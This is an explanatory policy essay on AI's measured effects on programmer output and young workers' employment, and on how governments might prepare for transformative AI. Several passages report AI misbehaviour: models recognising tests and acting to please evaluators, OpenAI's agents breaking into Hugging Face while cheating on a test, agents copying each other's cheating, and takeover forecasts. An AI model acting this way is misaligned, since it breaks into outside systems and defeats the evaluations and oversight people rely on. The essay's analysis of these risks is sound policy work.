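Official productivity statistics measure output per hour of work across the economy and can't isolate the effect of AI. Building data centres adds to national output, whether or not anyone gets much use from the models that run in them.

Economists therefore estimate the effect from smaller studies. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), Daron Acemoglu used a simple approximation:

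gain in productivity ≈ share of tasks that AI takes on × average cost saving on those tasks

If AI affects 4.6% of tasks and saves 14.4% on them, the gain is 0.046 × 0.144, or about 0.66% over ten years. Both inputs came from studies of tools that are now several years old. With 20% of tasks and a 30% saving, the gain would be 6%. Both results depend on savings on tasks turning into output, and the best evidence on whether they do concerns programmers.

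### Two studies of programmers

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before it is added to the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

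The study estimated AI's contribution to the increase by comparing each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracting the change among colleagues whose use hadn't changed. This gives a gain of roughly 1.5 times. The rest of the increase reached everyone at once, so this method can't show whether better models, the target or something else caused it. AI's contribution is therefore between 1.5 and 2.09 times. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, though productive people may simply use the tools more.

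The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers do not appear to have met the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. Reviewers had more trouble keeping up. Each handled about twice as many pull requests, and the share that got a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review expanded from 19% of pull requests to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which suggests that obvious failures did not become more common, but this measure doesn't show whether the code will become hard to maintain. The company put no limit on AI spending, so He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

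Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier, because by 2026 it was hard to find developers who weren't privately using AI. For people who had adopted every generation of tools, up to agents that work unsupervised, they estimated these effects:

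| Stage of the work | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 times |

The 2.8 in the second row is the often-quoted 180% rise in coding activity, and the 1.3 in the last row is the 30% rise in releases. The two studies broadly agree on pull requests, which both measured. He and colleagues didn't measure releases, and in the GitHub data most of the remaining gain disappears between the pull request and the release.

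### Where the gains get stuck

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a standard formula for two inputs that depend on each other. In a simplified version with equal weights, where *A* is the code that arrives from the previous stage and *H* is the human effort needed to review and release it, output is

*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 corresponds to their estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. If *A* and *H* are both 1, output is 1. Doubling both inputs doubles output, but doubling the code alone raises it only to 1.21, and multiplying the code by 1,000 raises it only to 1.26.

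Another bottleneck comes after release. Demirer and colleagues found a broad increase in new apps in four large app marketplaces since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release did not rise in any of the marketplaces. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them, and the data can't show which.

Some of the gap could reflect limits in the researchers' data, which come mainly from public projects and miss most software that companies write for their own use. The researchers also relied partly on internal records from Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells coding tools, though a larger gain in releases than 30% would have served Microsoft's interests better.

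Bottlenecks can also move. The company that He and colleagues studied automated much of its reviewers' work, and if the resulting code holds up, releases could start to catch up with coding. Until then, bottlenecks give some protection to the people who review and release software, but less to those whose main job was to write the first version, many of whom are young.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

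The best-known employment figures come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP for 3.5 to 5 million employees a month and ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment of this age group in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%.

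Older workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there is no sign of widespread job losses. Firms have mostly hired fewer young people rather than laying them off. The declines are concentrated in occupations where Claude's users tend to hand tasks over to it, while employment is flat or rising where they tend to work with it.

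ADP supplied the data, helps fund the Stanford laboratory behind the study, and can review the paper to protect confidential information. ADP has no obvious reason to prefer a particular result. Fortune (2026) reports that it serves roughly one in six American workers.

European researchers find a similar pattern. Banque de France's *Generative AI* reports that permanent hires of young people in France have fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since the end of 2022, while total employment does not differ between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. *AI and the Labor Market* (2026), from Germany's ifo Institute, likewise reports that employment is falling among career starters in exposed occupations but is stable overall.

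Large job losses among the young workers most exposed to AI can barely change the national unemployment rate. Atkinson, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, calculated that if every job lost in this group had added one unemployed person, the US unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points, or about 170,000 people.

### Studies that find little or nothing

Economists at the New York Fed studied job adverts using Anthropic's measure of exposure to AI and found little sign of a distinct effect from AI (*Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?*, Liberty Street Economics, 2026). Fairlie and Wu used the government's monthly household survey to see whether this summer's graduates had unusual trouble finding work (*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, 2026). Edlich and Slok also used Anthropic's data, but looked at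 workers of all ages (*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, 2026). Both work for Apollo, an investment firm that owns data centres.

| Data | Comparison | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP payrolls | Workers aged 22 to 25 in more and less exposed occupations | November 2022 to June 2026 | 19% gap in employment |
| Online job adverts | More and less exposed occupations; junior and senior roles | 2018 to 2025 | Exposed occupations fell behind, but from before ChatGPT; no clear gap between junior and senior |
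| Official household survey | Recent graduates, older graduates and young people without degrees | Summer 2026 and the four years before | No significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment |
| Pay and employment by occupation | More and less exposed occupations, all ages | 2015 to 2025 | No detectable effect on employment; real wage growth 6.7% lower |

Some of these results are compatible. Fairlie and Wu's recent graduates include nurses and teachers, whose work is less exposed to AI than a programmer's. If a fifth of graduates were aiming for exposed occupations and one in ten of those couldn't find any job because of AI, unemployment among all recent graduates would rise by two percentage points. A survey with few recent graduates could miss that increase. If they took jobs in shops instead, unemployment wouldn't rise at all.

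The size of the decline also depends on the starting date. Compared with the least exposed occupations, employment of young people in the most exposed ones rose during the pandemic to about 13 percentage points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30 points. The decline is therefore about 30 points measured from the peak, but about 17 measured from 2018–2019. The first 13 points of the decline were a return to the earlier level, and AI need not have caused them.

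But a return to normal should have ended in late 2022, when these occupations reached normal levels. In ADP's payroll data, the gap kept widening for more than three years after that, while in the job adverts it stabilised after 2023. Choosing a different starting date can't remove that disagreement. Adverts measure hiring imperfectly, since one advert can fill ten jobs or none, but payroll data also has problems.

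ADP's customers aren't typical. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their sample with a large official survey for 2022 to 2024. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was about 13% at ADP's customers but only 2% in the survey, which could easily be due to chance. In professional services, information and finance, the gaps were similar, at 23% and 21%. The results differed mainly in education, health and public administration. The ADP figure may therefore be about right for young office workers but far too high for young people in general.

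Education could also distort the estimates, because exposed occupations employ more graduates and the pandemic may have hurt graduates' skills or prospects for reasons unrelated to AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for education, their estimate for the most exposed fifth falls from about 18% to 9%. Adding controls for interest rates and remote work lowers one version of the estimate to 5%, plus or minus about 15 points. But models are especially good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so controlling for education may also remove part of AI's real effect.

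Young workers' difficulties may also have causes other than AI. Google's economists blamed higher interest rates, according to Fortune, though Google, like all companies that sell AI, has an interest in the answer. Controlling for interest rates alone leaves the ADP estimate almost unchanged. Liberty Street Economics attributes 64% of the recent rise in young graduates' unemployment to remote work, which makes new employees harder to train. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* attributes most of young people's difficulties to a general fall in job openings. These explanations can all be partly true, because newcomers suffer most when firms hire less, and AI may affect which newcomers are hurt.

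It seems likely that junior hiring has fallen in exposed office occupations and that AI is one of the causes. Official figures support the payroll data in those industries, and two European institutions report the same pattern. AI could account for a small or large share of the decline.

The evidence on pay is more limited. Edlich and Slok found a slowdown concentrated among low earners and no significant effect among top earners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed occupations, but their data leave out bonuses and overtime. Employers rarely cut wages quickly, so any effect on pay could take time to appear.

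### Better data and notice of layoffs

American law requires most employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. In March 2025, New York State added a box to its layoff notice form for employers to tick if automation or AI contributed, but no employer ticked it for most of the first year. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed requiring large companies to report AI-related job cuts to the Labor Department every quarter.

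Advance notice of layoffs helps workers because they can start looking for work before their pay stops. But layoff notices are a weak measure of AI's effects. A company may blame AI for cuts that weak sales caused, or not mention AI, to avoid a dispute with its staff. A company that stops hiring junior staff without laying anyone off has nothing to report.

It would be more useful to add each worker's occupation to the wage records that employers already file for unemployment insurance. Most states don't collect this information. With it, researchers could follow hiring by age and occupation for nearly the whole workforce, without relying on data from ADP's customers. The change is worth making even if there is no further bad news, because good researchers using the present data disagree about whether the effect exists.

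### Retraining and first jobs

Retraining has a mixed record. The main American programme for workers who lost jobs to imports, Trade Adjustment Assistance, paid for training and extended their unemployment benefits. An official evaluation in 2012 found that participants earned less than similar workers four years later, partly because they had spent so long out of work. Benjamin Hyman later compared workers whose applications went to lenient officials with those whose applications went to strict ones. He found that workers who got help earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although the yearly gain had faded by the end. Programmes that screen applicants and train them for particular local employers have done better, raising earnings by 12 to 34% in randomised trials.

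Training is most promising when experienced workers are losing jobs in one occupation while employers in another can't fill vacancies. According to the New York Fed's survey, firms have so far responded to AI mainly by retraining their own staff. This is an argument against a large public training programme now.

Young people who never got a first job need a different kind of help. Economists who followed Canadian graduates found that those who left college in a typical recession earned about 9% less at first and took around ten years to catch up. Britain's Future Jobs Fund, which paid for six-month jobs for unemployed young people after the 2008 crisis, made participants about 11 percentage points more likely to be in ordinary work two years later. Payroll data already suggest that hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI is falling while hiring of older workers holds up. A subsidy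 like Britain's would make sense if official data confirmed that this was still happening.

### Wage insurance

People who lose a long-held job often find another that pays less. A classic study of Pennsylvania workers in the 1980s found that those who lost long-held jobs at struggling firms were still earning about 25% less five or six years later. Wage insurance replaces part of that loss, but only once they are working again.

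Trade Adjustment Assistance had a version for workers over 50 that paid half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. Someone whose pay fell from $60,000 to $44,000 would get $8,000 a year and reach the limit after 15 months. Hyman, Kovak and Leive found that workers just old enough to qualify went back to work sooner than those just too young, and earned more in total.

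Wage insurance wouldn't help a graduate with no previous wage to insure. It would make sense to introduce it when experienced workers in exposed occupations start losing jobs and taking lower-paid ones. Neither the payroll data nor the New York Fed's survey shows this on any scale, but a scheme is much easier to set up before a wave of layoffs than during one.

### Taxes and public dividends

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% and equipment and software at about 5%. A firm might therefore replace a worker with software that is no better or cheaper, just because the tax is lower. Narrowing the difference would reduce that incentive. But the American factories that benefited most from earlier tax breaks on equipment also hired more people, so a tax on AI could eliminate jobs as well as save them. It would also be hard to define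 what to tax, because nearly all software now contains some AI.

The stronger reason to change taxes would be to protect revenue. If labour's share of national income fell for several years while profits rose, a government that relied on taxing wages would run short of money just as more people needed help.

A public dividend pays everyone a share of the economy's income, whether or not they work. Alaska has paid one from its oil fund since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 a year. Jones and Marinescu found that the dividend didn't reduce overall employment, though more people worked part-time. Larger payments may affect work more. In a trial that Sam Altman helped fund, low-income Americans who got $1,000 a month for three years worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group. Neither example shows how a dividend would affect people whose occupation has disappeared.

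Paying every American $1,000 a year would cost about $340 billion. A fund that earned 4% a year would need $8.5 trillion to cover it. The case for a dividend would be strong if output per person rose quickly while employment fell among adults of all ages and didn't recover. There was no such fall in employment in mid-2026. But a fund that size would take many years to build, so a government that waited for employment to fall would have to pay the first dividends out of taxes.

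## How far today's tasks prepare for more capable systems

Some preparations for transformative AI are slow. A fund that could pay for a public dividend would take many years to build, evaluators need practice, and regulators need staff before they can use their powers. Some of this preparation happens through ordinary work, since an institute that tests models' hacking abilities this year should be better at it next year. People who work on AI policy disagree about how much that will help once AI systems are far more capable, a debate that began in some form long before ChatGPT.

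### Near-term and long-term camps

Baum (2016) described a dispute over superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and celebrities such as Elon Musk thought it was a grave danger that people should worry about immediately. Microsoft researcher Kate Crawford called this worry a distraction from the problems AI was already causing.

Several researchers then tried to bring the two sides together. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the two sets of issues are connected. For example, a hospital investigating why a model suggested a dose needs some of the same tools as a developer investigating whether a model is hiding something.

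In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Prunkl and Whittlestone objected to the labels "near-term" and "long-term". People who say "long-term" may mean that the AI is more advanced than today's, or that its effects are long-lasting, uncertain, or extreme. These don't always go together. For example, the Hugging Face break-in happened to a real company this summer, yet people who worry about superintelligence cite it as evidence.

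Stix and Maas, in *Bridging the gap* (2021), proposed an "incompletely theorised agreement", a term from legal theory for people agreeing on what to do without agreeing why. A consumer group worried about biased loan decisions and a researcher worried about rogue AI could both support a legal right of access for outside evaluators. This approach works well when both sides want the same policy, but not when one wants to pause AI development and the other wants hospitals to adopt AI faster, which is roughly where the debate is now.

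### Building institutions before they are needed

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and Korinek (2024) argued that governments have to regulate how developers build and release the most capable models, as well as how people use them. They complained that an apartment building got more public oversight than a frontier model. They wanted regulators to have information from developers, staff who could understand it, and standards they could revise as they learned more. Regulators could then relax the rules if AI proved less dangerous than expected.

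*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues for fewer restrictions now and much more preparation. It assumes that transformative AI could arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be like, that governments will have to oversee it in some way, and that building the capacity to do so takes years. It therefore recommends starting immediately on reporting duties, whistleblower protection, government testing, security and hiring, and adopting stricter rules only when evidence supports them.

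The radical part of Winter and Bullock's proposal is the budget. They would spend almost without limit on measures that will probably achieve nothing but have an expected benefit greater than their cost, provided the measures don't slow innovation. For example, a $1 billion measure with a 5% chance of preventing $100 billion of harm has an expected benefit of $5 billion. Without the condition about innovation, the same arithmetic could justify nearly anything, including two policies that cancel each other out.

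On this view, even dull requirements are useful practice. When the EU's AI Office asks developers how they protect their models, it gets some answers and learns what to ask next time.

### Adoption and resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor named the second view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They count electricity as a normal technology, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. In their view, the invention of new AI methods, the development of products, and adoption by people and firms each have their own speed limits, so they expect the large economic and social effects to take decades. They also expect people to stay in control, with more and more jobs consisting of directing and checking AI.

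Their main defence against catastrophe is resilience, the ability of a society to withstand harm and recover from it. Patching a hospital's software and keeping enough staff to run the benefits office by hand both add to resilience. A follow-up essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, contrasts this with keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands, which relies on a single chokepoint and fails if somebody steals the model or builds another. Governments that neglect resilience may later have to take harsher and less effective measures.

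Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put more emphasis on how far AI could change society, but still expect the speed of that change to depend on people and organisations. They give the example of medicine, where AI may find drugs quickly but clinical trials still take years. They ask how regulators could make the trials faster without making them less safe, whereas defenders of the present system often stop at observing that trials are slow.

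For people with this view, work like the benefits office's is the main task, whatever comes later.

### Slowing down before a fast transition

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave a much more alarming forecast in Toronto in November. He thinks the chance of an AI takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that by a takeover he meant AI systems pursuing their own goals and making the important decisions, with people who want to stop them as powerless as an individual against the American military.

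He has given two other estimates that are easy to confuse with that one. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his estimate for the coming year. If it rests on the same assumptions as the 50% figure, 40 of those 50 percentage points fall in the second and third years. He also sees a one in three chance that within a year there could be a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government, according to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). This estimate can be higher than the 10% because an AI able to overthrow the government might not do so.

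These are one expert's judgements, though *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosted the lectures, also said superintelligence is closer than expected.

Christiano also distrusts tests, because models can detect them and change their behaviour to match what the evaluator seems to want. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he also worries AI could go from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability within months, before anyone could organise a response. He wants developers to stop training bigger, smarter models until companies and governments have a reliable way to slow down later.

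The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, has similar concerns. Its central prediction is that AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* says the group's biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is over whether this loop will begin within two to ten years. If it does, estimates of what AI can't do will soon be out of date.

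### Putting present harms first

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors raised Crawford's objection again in 2023, after an open letter asked laboratories to pause training more powerful models for six months. They said the letter focused on imaginary risks and ignored harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data without permission.

People who hold this view point to identifiable victims, such as the housing benefit claimants whom Britain's algorithm wrongly flagged, many of whom had little money or time to argue. Some critics add that talk of superintelligence benefits developers by making their products sound powerful and shifting discussion from what developers owe people now to what might happen later.

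The EU's power to fine frontier developers took effect on time this summer, but the EU postponed its rules for hiring and credit systems, so job applicants will wait longer for those protections. This fits the complaint that lawmakers care more about distant risks, but it doesn't prove it, because missing technical standards explain part of the delay.

### The speed of progress

The disagreement about speed is partly about what to measure. Models have improved very fast on tests, but change inside firms has been slower. In the New York Fed's survey, use of AI was growing quickly but most firms had invested only modestly, which so far supports Narayanan and Kapoor.

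It is harder to tell whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so capable that a company would rather do its research with this AI alone than with the world's best researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

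Their main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before, a speed-up that METR guessed was mostly due to AI. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave estimates from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive forecast from Lifland and colleagues gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors. In February, the same group had found that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in its scenario, a figure it later raised to about 75% (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). Its forecasts have therefore moved in both directions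 within a year, which is to the group's credit but is also a reason not to plan around a particular month.

Other estimates are slower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, cites a simple METR model in which AI does more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. IFP also notes that, as of August, Epoch AI had seen no recent speed-up in its own tests.

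Another reason for doubt comes from Kapoor and colleagues, who asked AI agents to carry out open-ended research and write papers. Expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. AI is much better at work whose success a computer can check, such as mathematical proofs. Some AI research can be checked this way, such as making a training program faster, but deciding which question to study can't. If progress on checkable work doesn't carry over to the rest, the loop could stall while test scores keep rising.

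It would be a mistake to assume that AI progress will stall. Mowshowitz sensibly argues that a plan should work whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027.

### Danger before release

Slow adoption gives society time to prepare if the greatest dangers come from wide use, but it gives much less protection against a model that causes harm inside the company that built it.

The Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents did real damage during testing, settled part of the question of how far today's tasks prepare for more capable systems. According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly concluded that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people could control more capable systems.

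The panel is right that one success doesn't guarantee the next. But the incident is weak evidence for a takeover, since the agents were trying to cheat on a test. It is also some evidence for resilience, because Hugging Face announced the breach before OpenAI knew its own models were responsible. A society with many capable defenders would catch some failures a developer misses.

IFP describes another danger that could arise before release. If a company uses AI to build better AI and keeps the results for itself, its private models could get so far ahead of everyone else's that the company gains an enormous advantage in business or hacking. Post-deployment monitoring would not detect this, because customers would not be using the private models.

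### How quickly institutions can grow

Governments can write a procedure quickly, but hiring and security take longer. The White House finished its testing framework in two months, and Britain built the leading government institute in about three years. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that even developing the option to protect some models against foreign states could take years, because the developer has to secure a model while huge numbers of people are using it.

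More money would help the Commerce Department's testing centre. IFP wants it to have 184 staff and at least $84 million a year, which is several times its present budget but still very little for a government. However, the centre would have to compete with AI companies for staff, and even with a larger budget, new evaluators would need years to gain experience.

Winter and Bullock agree with Christiano that institutional capacity takes a long time to build. They recommend starting now and leaving AI development alone, while Christiano sees the delay as a reason to slow development, because a government that is still hiring when the danger appears will be too late. Which view is right depends mostly on forecasts of how long institutions take to build and when transformative AI will arrive. If institutions need five years, starting now is enough if transformative AI is ten years away, but not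 if it is two years away.

### Whether attention is scarce

In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found in 2025 that reading about existential risks from AI made people more worried about those risks but no less worried about its present harms.

Officials have less capacity to work on both problems at once. The AI Office has only a few dozen specialists, who can't examine a hiring tool while they are reading a developer's system card. Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so a frontier safety bill and a bill on hiring software do compete for legislators' time. The fourth view is therefore weak as a claim about public opinion but much stronger as a claim about staff and legislation. Measures that serve both purposes help, since an evaluator with a legal right to inspect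 a model could look for both bias and hacking ability.

### What carries over, task by task

| Task today | What should carry over | What may break |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' tests of dangerous abilities | Skill in drawing out what a model can do; thresholds fixed in advance | Tests that models already pass; results from models that recognise a test |
| Government tests | Secure facilities, trained staff and working contacts with developers | A review shortly before release, when the developer has used the model for months |
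| Legal duties on developers | Powers to demand documents and access; protected channels for whistleblowers | Duties that start only at release; definitions that rely on computing power alone |
| Embedded assessments | Access rights, standard contracts and evaluators who know the company | Findings about a model that the company has already replaced |
| A deployer's acceptance test | Real cases, known error rates and a way to return to manual work | A fixed set of questions; graders who can't tell a correct answer from a plausible one |
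| Human review | Authority to stop the system; planted errors to measure the catch rate | Reading every output; reviewers who understand less than the model |
| Approval by sector regulators | Knowledge of what an error does to a patient or borrower; power to withdraw a product | Approval of one version for one stated use |
| Incident reporting | Shared definitions, deadlines and a habit of investigating near misses | Reports that depend on a victim noticing, or on logs that an agent could alter |
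| Liability and insurance | Clear responsibility for ordinary losses | Compensation for harm that no company could afford and nobody could reverse |
| Employment statistics | Records of hiring by age and occupation | Data that arrive a year late, if jobs change within months |

Saturated tests are the easiest of these problems to fix, since evaluators can write harder ones. But a test can compare a model with an expert only while experts can do the task. After that, evaluators need another way to decide what a good answer is. Harder questions also wouldn't address the UN panel's warning that future models might understand today's safeguards well enough to plan around them.

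Human review will remain reliable longer for some tasks than for others. A computer can check a mathematical proof even if few people understand it, and an adjuster can compare a figure in a summary with the figure in the file. A manager reading a proposed ten-year strategy has no such check. She could ask a second model to review it, but the agents in Vaid's experiments copied one another's cheating, so she would need reasons to think that the two models don't share faults.

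Speed is a separate problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose measuring it by having developers publish how long each system takes to build and how long it takes to check. More evaluators can check more models, but they don't make each check faster. METR's study of research at Anthropic took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. If a developer produced an importantly different model every week, eleven such teams working in rotation could study every one. That would take fewer than 30 people, which is quite affordable, but each report would still arrive eleven weeks late and describe a model eleven versions old.

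Evaluators could use AI to shorten some checks, or monitor continuously instead of writing a report at the end. Otherwise the developer has to wait for the evaluation to finish. A rule requiring that wait would need to apply when the developer starts using a model internally, because by release the model may already have helped to build its successors.

### Sixteen months and thirteen months

The EU's 16-month delay of its rules for high-risk AI, from August 2026 to December 2027, allows a rough comparison between the pace of law and the pace of AI. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in the 13 months between October 2025 and November 2026, or about 3 percentage points a month. At that rate, the score would rise about 48 points in 16 months.

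The new starting date falls almost 13 months after the latest score. If the score rose by as many percentage points over that period as over the 13 months before it, it would reach about 80%. Scores on tests like this often follow an S-shaped curve, however, so it may be better to project the odds, the ratio of successes to failures. The odds rose from 0.026 to 0.70, a factor of about 27. Another 27-fold rise would take them to about 19, or a score of 95%. If progress stopped, the score would stay at 41%.

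The range from 41% to 95% is too wide to be a forecast, but it means that officials writing standards for December 2027 can't assume AI systems will still have today's weaknesses. Having companies look for missing files, a common failure in 2025, could be pointless by the time the standards apply.

The comparison doesn't show that the postponed rules will be obsolete. However good a system becomes, an applicant will still want to know that it rejected her, and logs will be at least as useful as they are now. The index covers freelance projects and leaves out work that involves judging people, so it doesn't measure how well AI chooses employees. Comparing one of the fastest-moving tests with a rule that lawmakers deliberately postponed is also a little unfair. The EU can act faster than this suggests, since the amendment took only about eight months to go from proposal to law.

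### Rules that lock in the wrong design

One objection to preparing early is that a government may commit itself to a bad design. Winter and Bullock take this objection seriously and give several examples. Congress passed a law on digital home taping in 1992, but personal computers soon made the law mostly obsolete. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on another model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. The legislature would have needed a new bill to change the limit.

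The EU allowed for more revision, but built its frontier rules around models instead of the companies that make them. As a result, it is often unclear whether a developer that modifies a model has made a new one and taken on all the duties that come with it.

Winter and Bullock reply that lawmakers should fix the purpose of a rule and let an agency update the details. They also favour rules that take effect only when something specific happens, such as a law that could require stronger security once a model reaches a given level of hacking ability and place no burden on developers until then. Gathering information carries less risk of lock-in than a ban or a licence, because a bad reporting form is fairly easy to replace.

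This reply is good but incomplete. An agency with the power to tighten a definition can also loosen it when a powerful company complains, much as developers revise their own thresholds. Winter and Bullock accept that flexible rules can weaken democratic control, and want legislators to limit and supervise the agency. Waiting can lock in a bad design too. In 2025, the House wanted to ban state AI laws for ten years. If Congress had enacted the ban, reversing it would have taken another act of Congress.

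### Five criteria and two measures

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. IFP examined the request and concluded that the risks were uncertain but serious enough to prepare for. It proposed five criteria for choosing policies in the meantime.

They can be tried on two measures. One, similar to a provision in the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to tell the government within 72 hours if a model they use internally causes a serious safety incident. The other would ban new AI data centres nationwide.

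| IFP's criterion | Reporting internal incidents | Banning new data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm | Passes if the definition is narrow, such as unauthorised access to outside systems | Fails: a ban affects a hospital's summaries as well as the training of a dangerous model |
| Slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible | Passes: customers can keep using the same products | Fails: computing power becomes scarcer and more expensive |
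| Cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks prove unlikely | Passes: the reports would also help with ordinary security | Probably fails: some residents may gain, but lost services and investment could cost far more |
| Don't systematically disadvantage cautious companies and countries | Passes with care: a company that looks harder will find more to report | Fails: the country with the ban falls behind countries without one |
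| Don't create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse | Passes if the office receives reports but can't block models | Mostly passes: a ban needs little new machinery |

The reporting duty needs some work to meet the fourth criterion. Anthropic found its fourth break-in only after more searching, and a less careful company would have had nothing to report. Congress could reduce this unfairness to careful companies by requiring every developer to monitor its agents and by keeping the first report confidential. The duty would also fill a gap in state law. IFP notes that neither California's nor New York's law would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face break-in.

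IFP wants the United States to build more data centres, so a ban unsurprisingly does badly on its criteria. Someone who cares most about electricity bills or water would choose other criteria. But even without IFP's criteria, the ban is poorly targeted as a response to dangerous AI, because developers could keep training models in the data centres they already have while hospitals and benefits offices competed with them for the remaining capacity.

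Christiano's proposal to stop training bigger models is a harder case. It targets the dangerous activity and lets people keep using existing models, but it would sacrifice a lot if the risks turned out to be small, and it would put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage unless others joined. It therefore fails the third criterion and probably the fourth. Someone who believes that a takeover within three years is as likely as not would reasonably accept those drawbacks and reject criteria that ruled the pause out. IFP's criteria help people who are unsure about the danger choose what to do first, but people can't use them to estimate how large the danger is.
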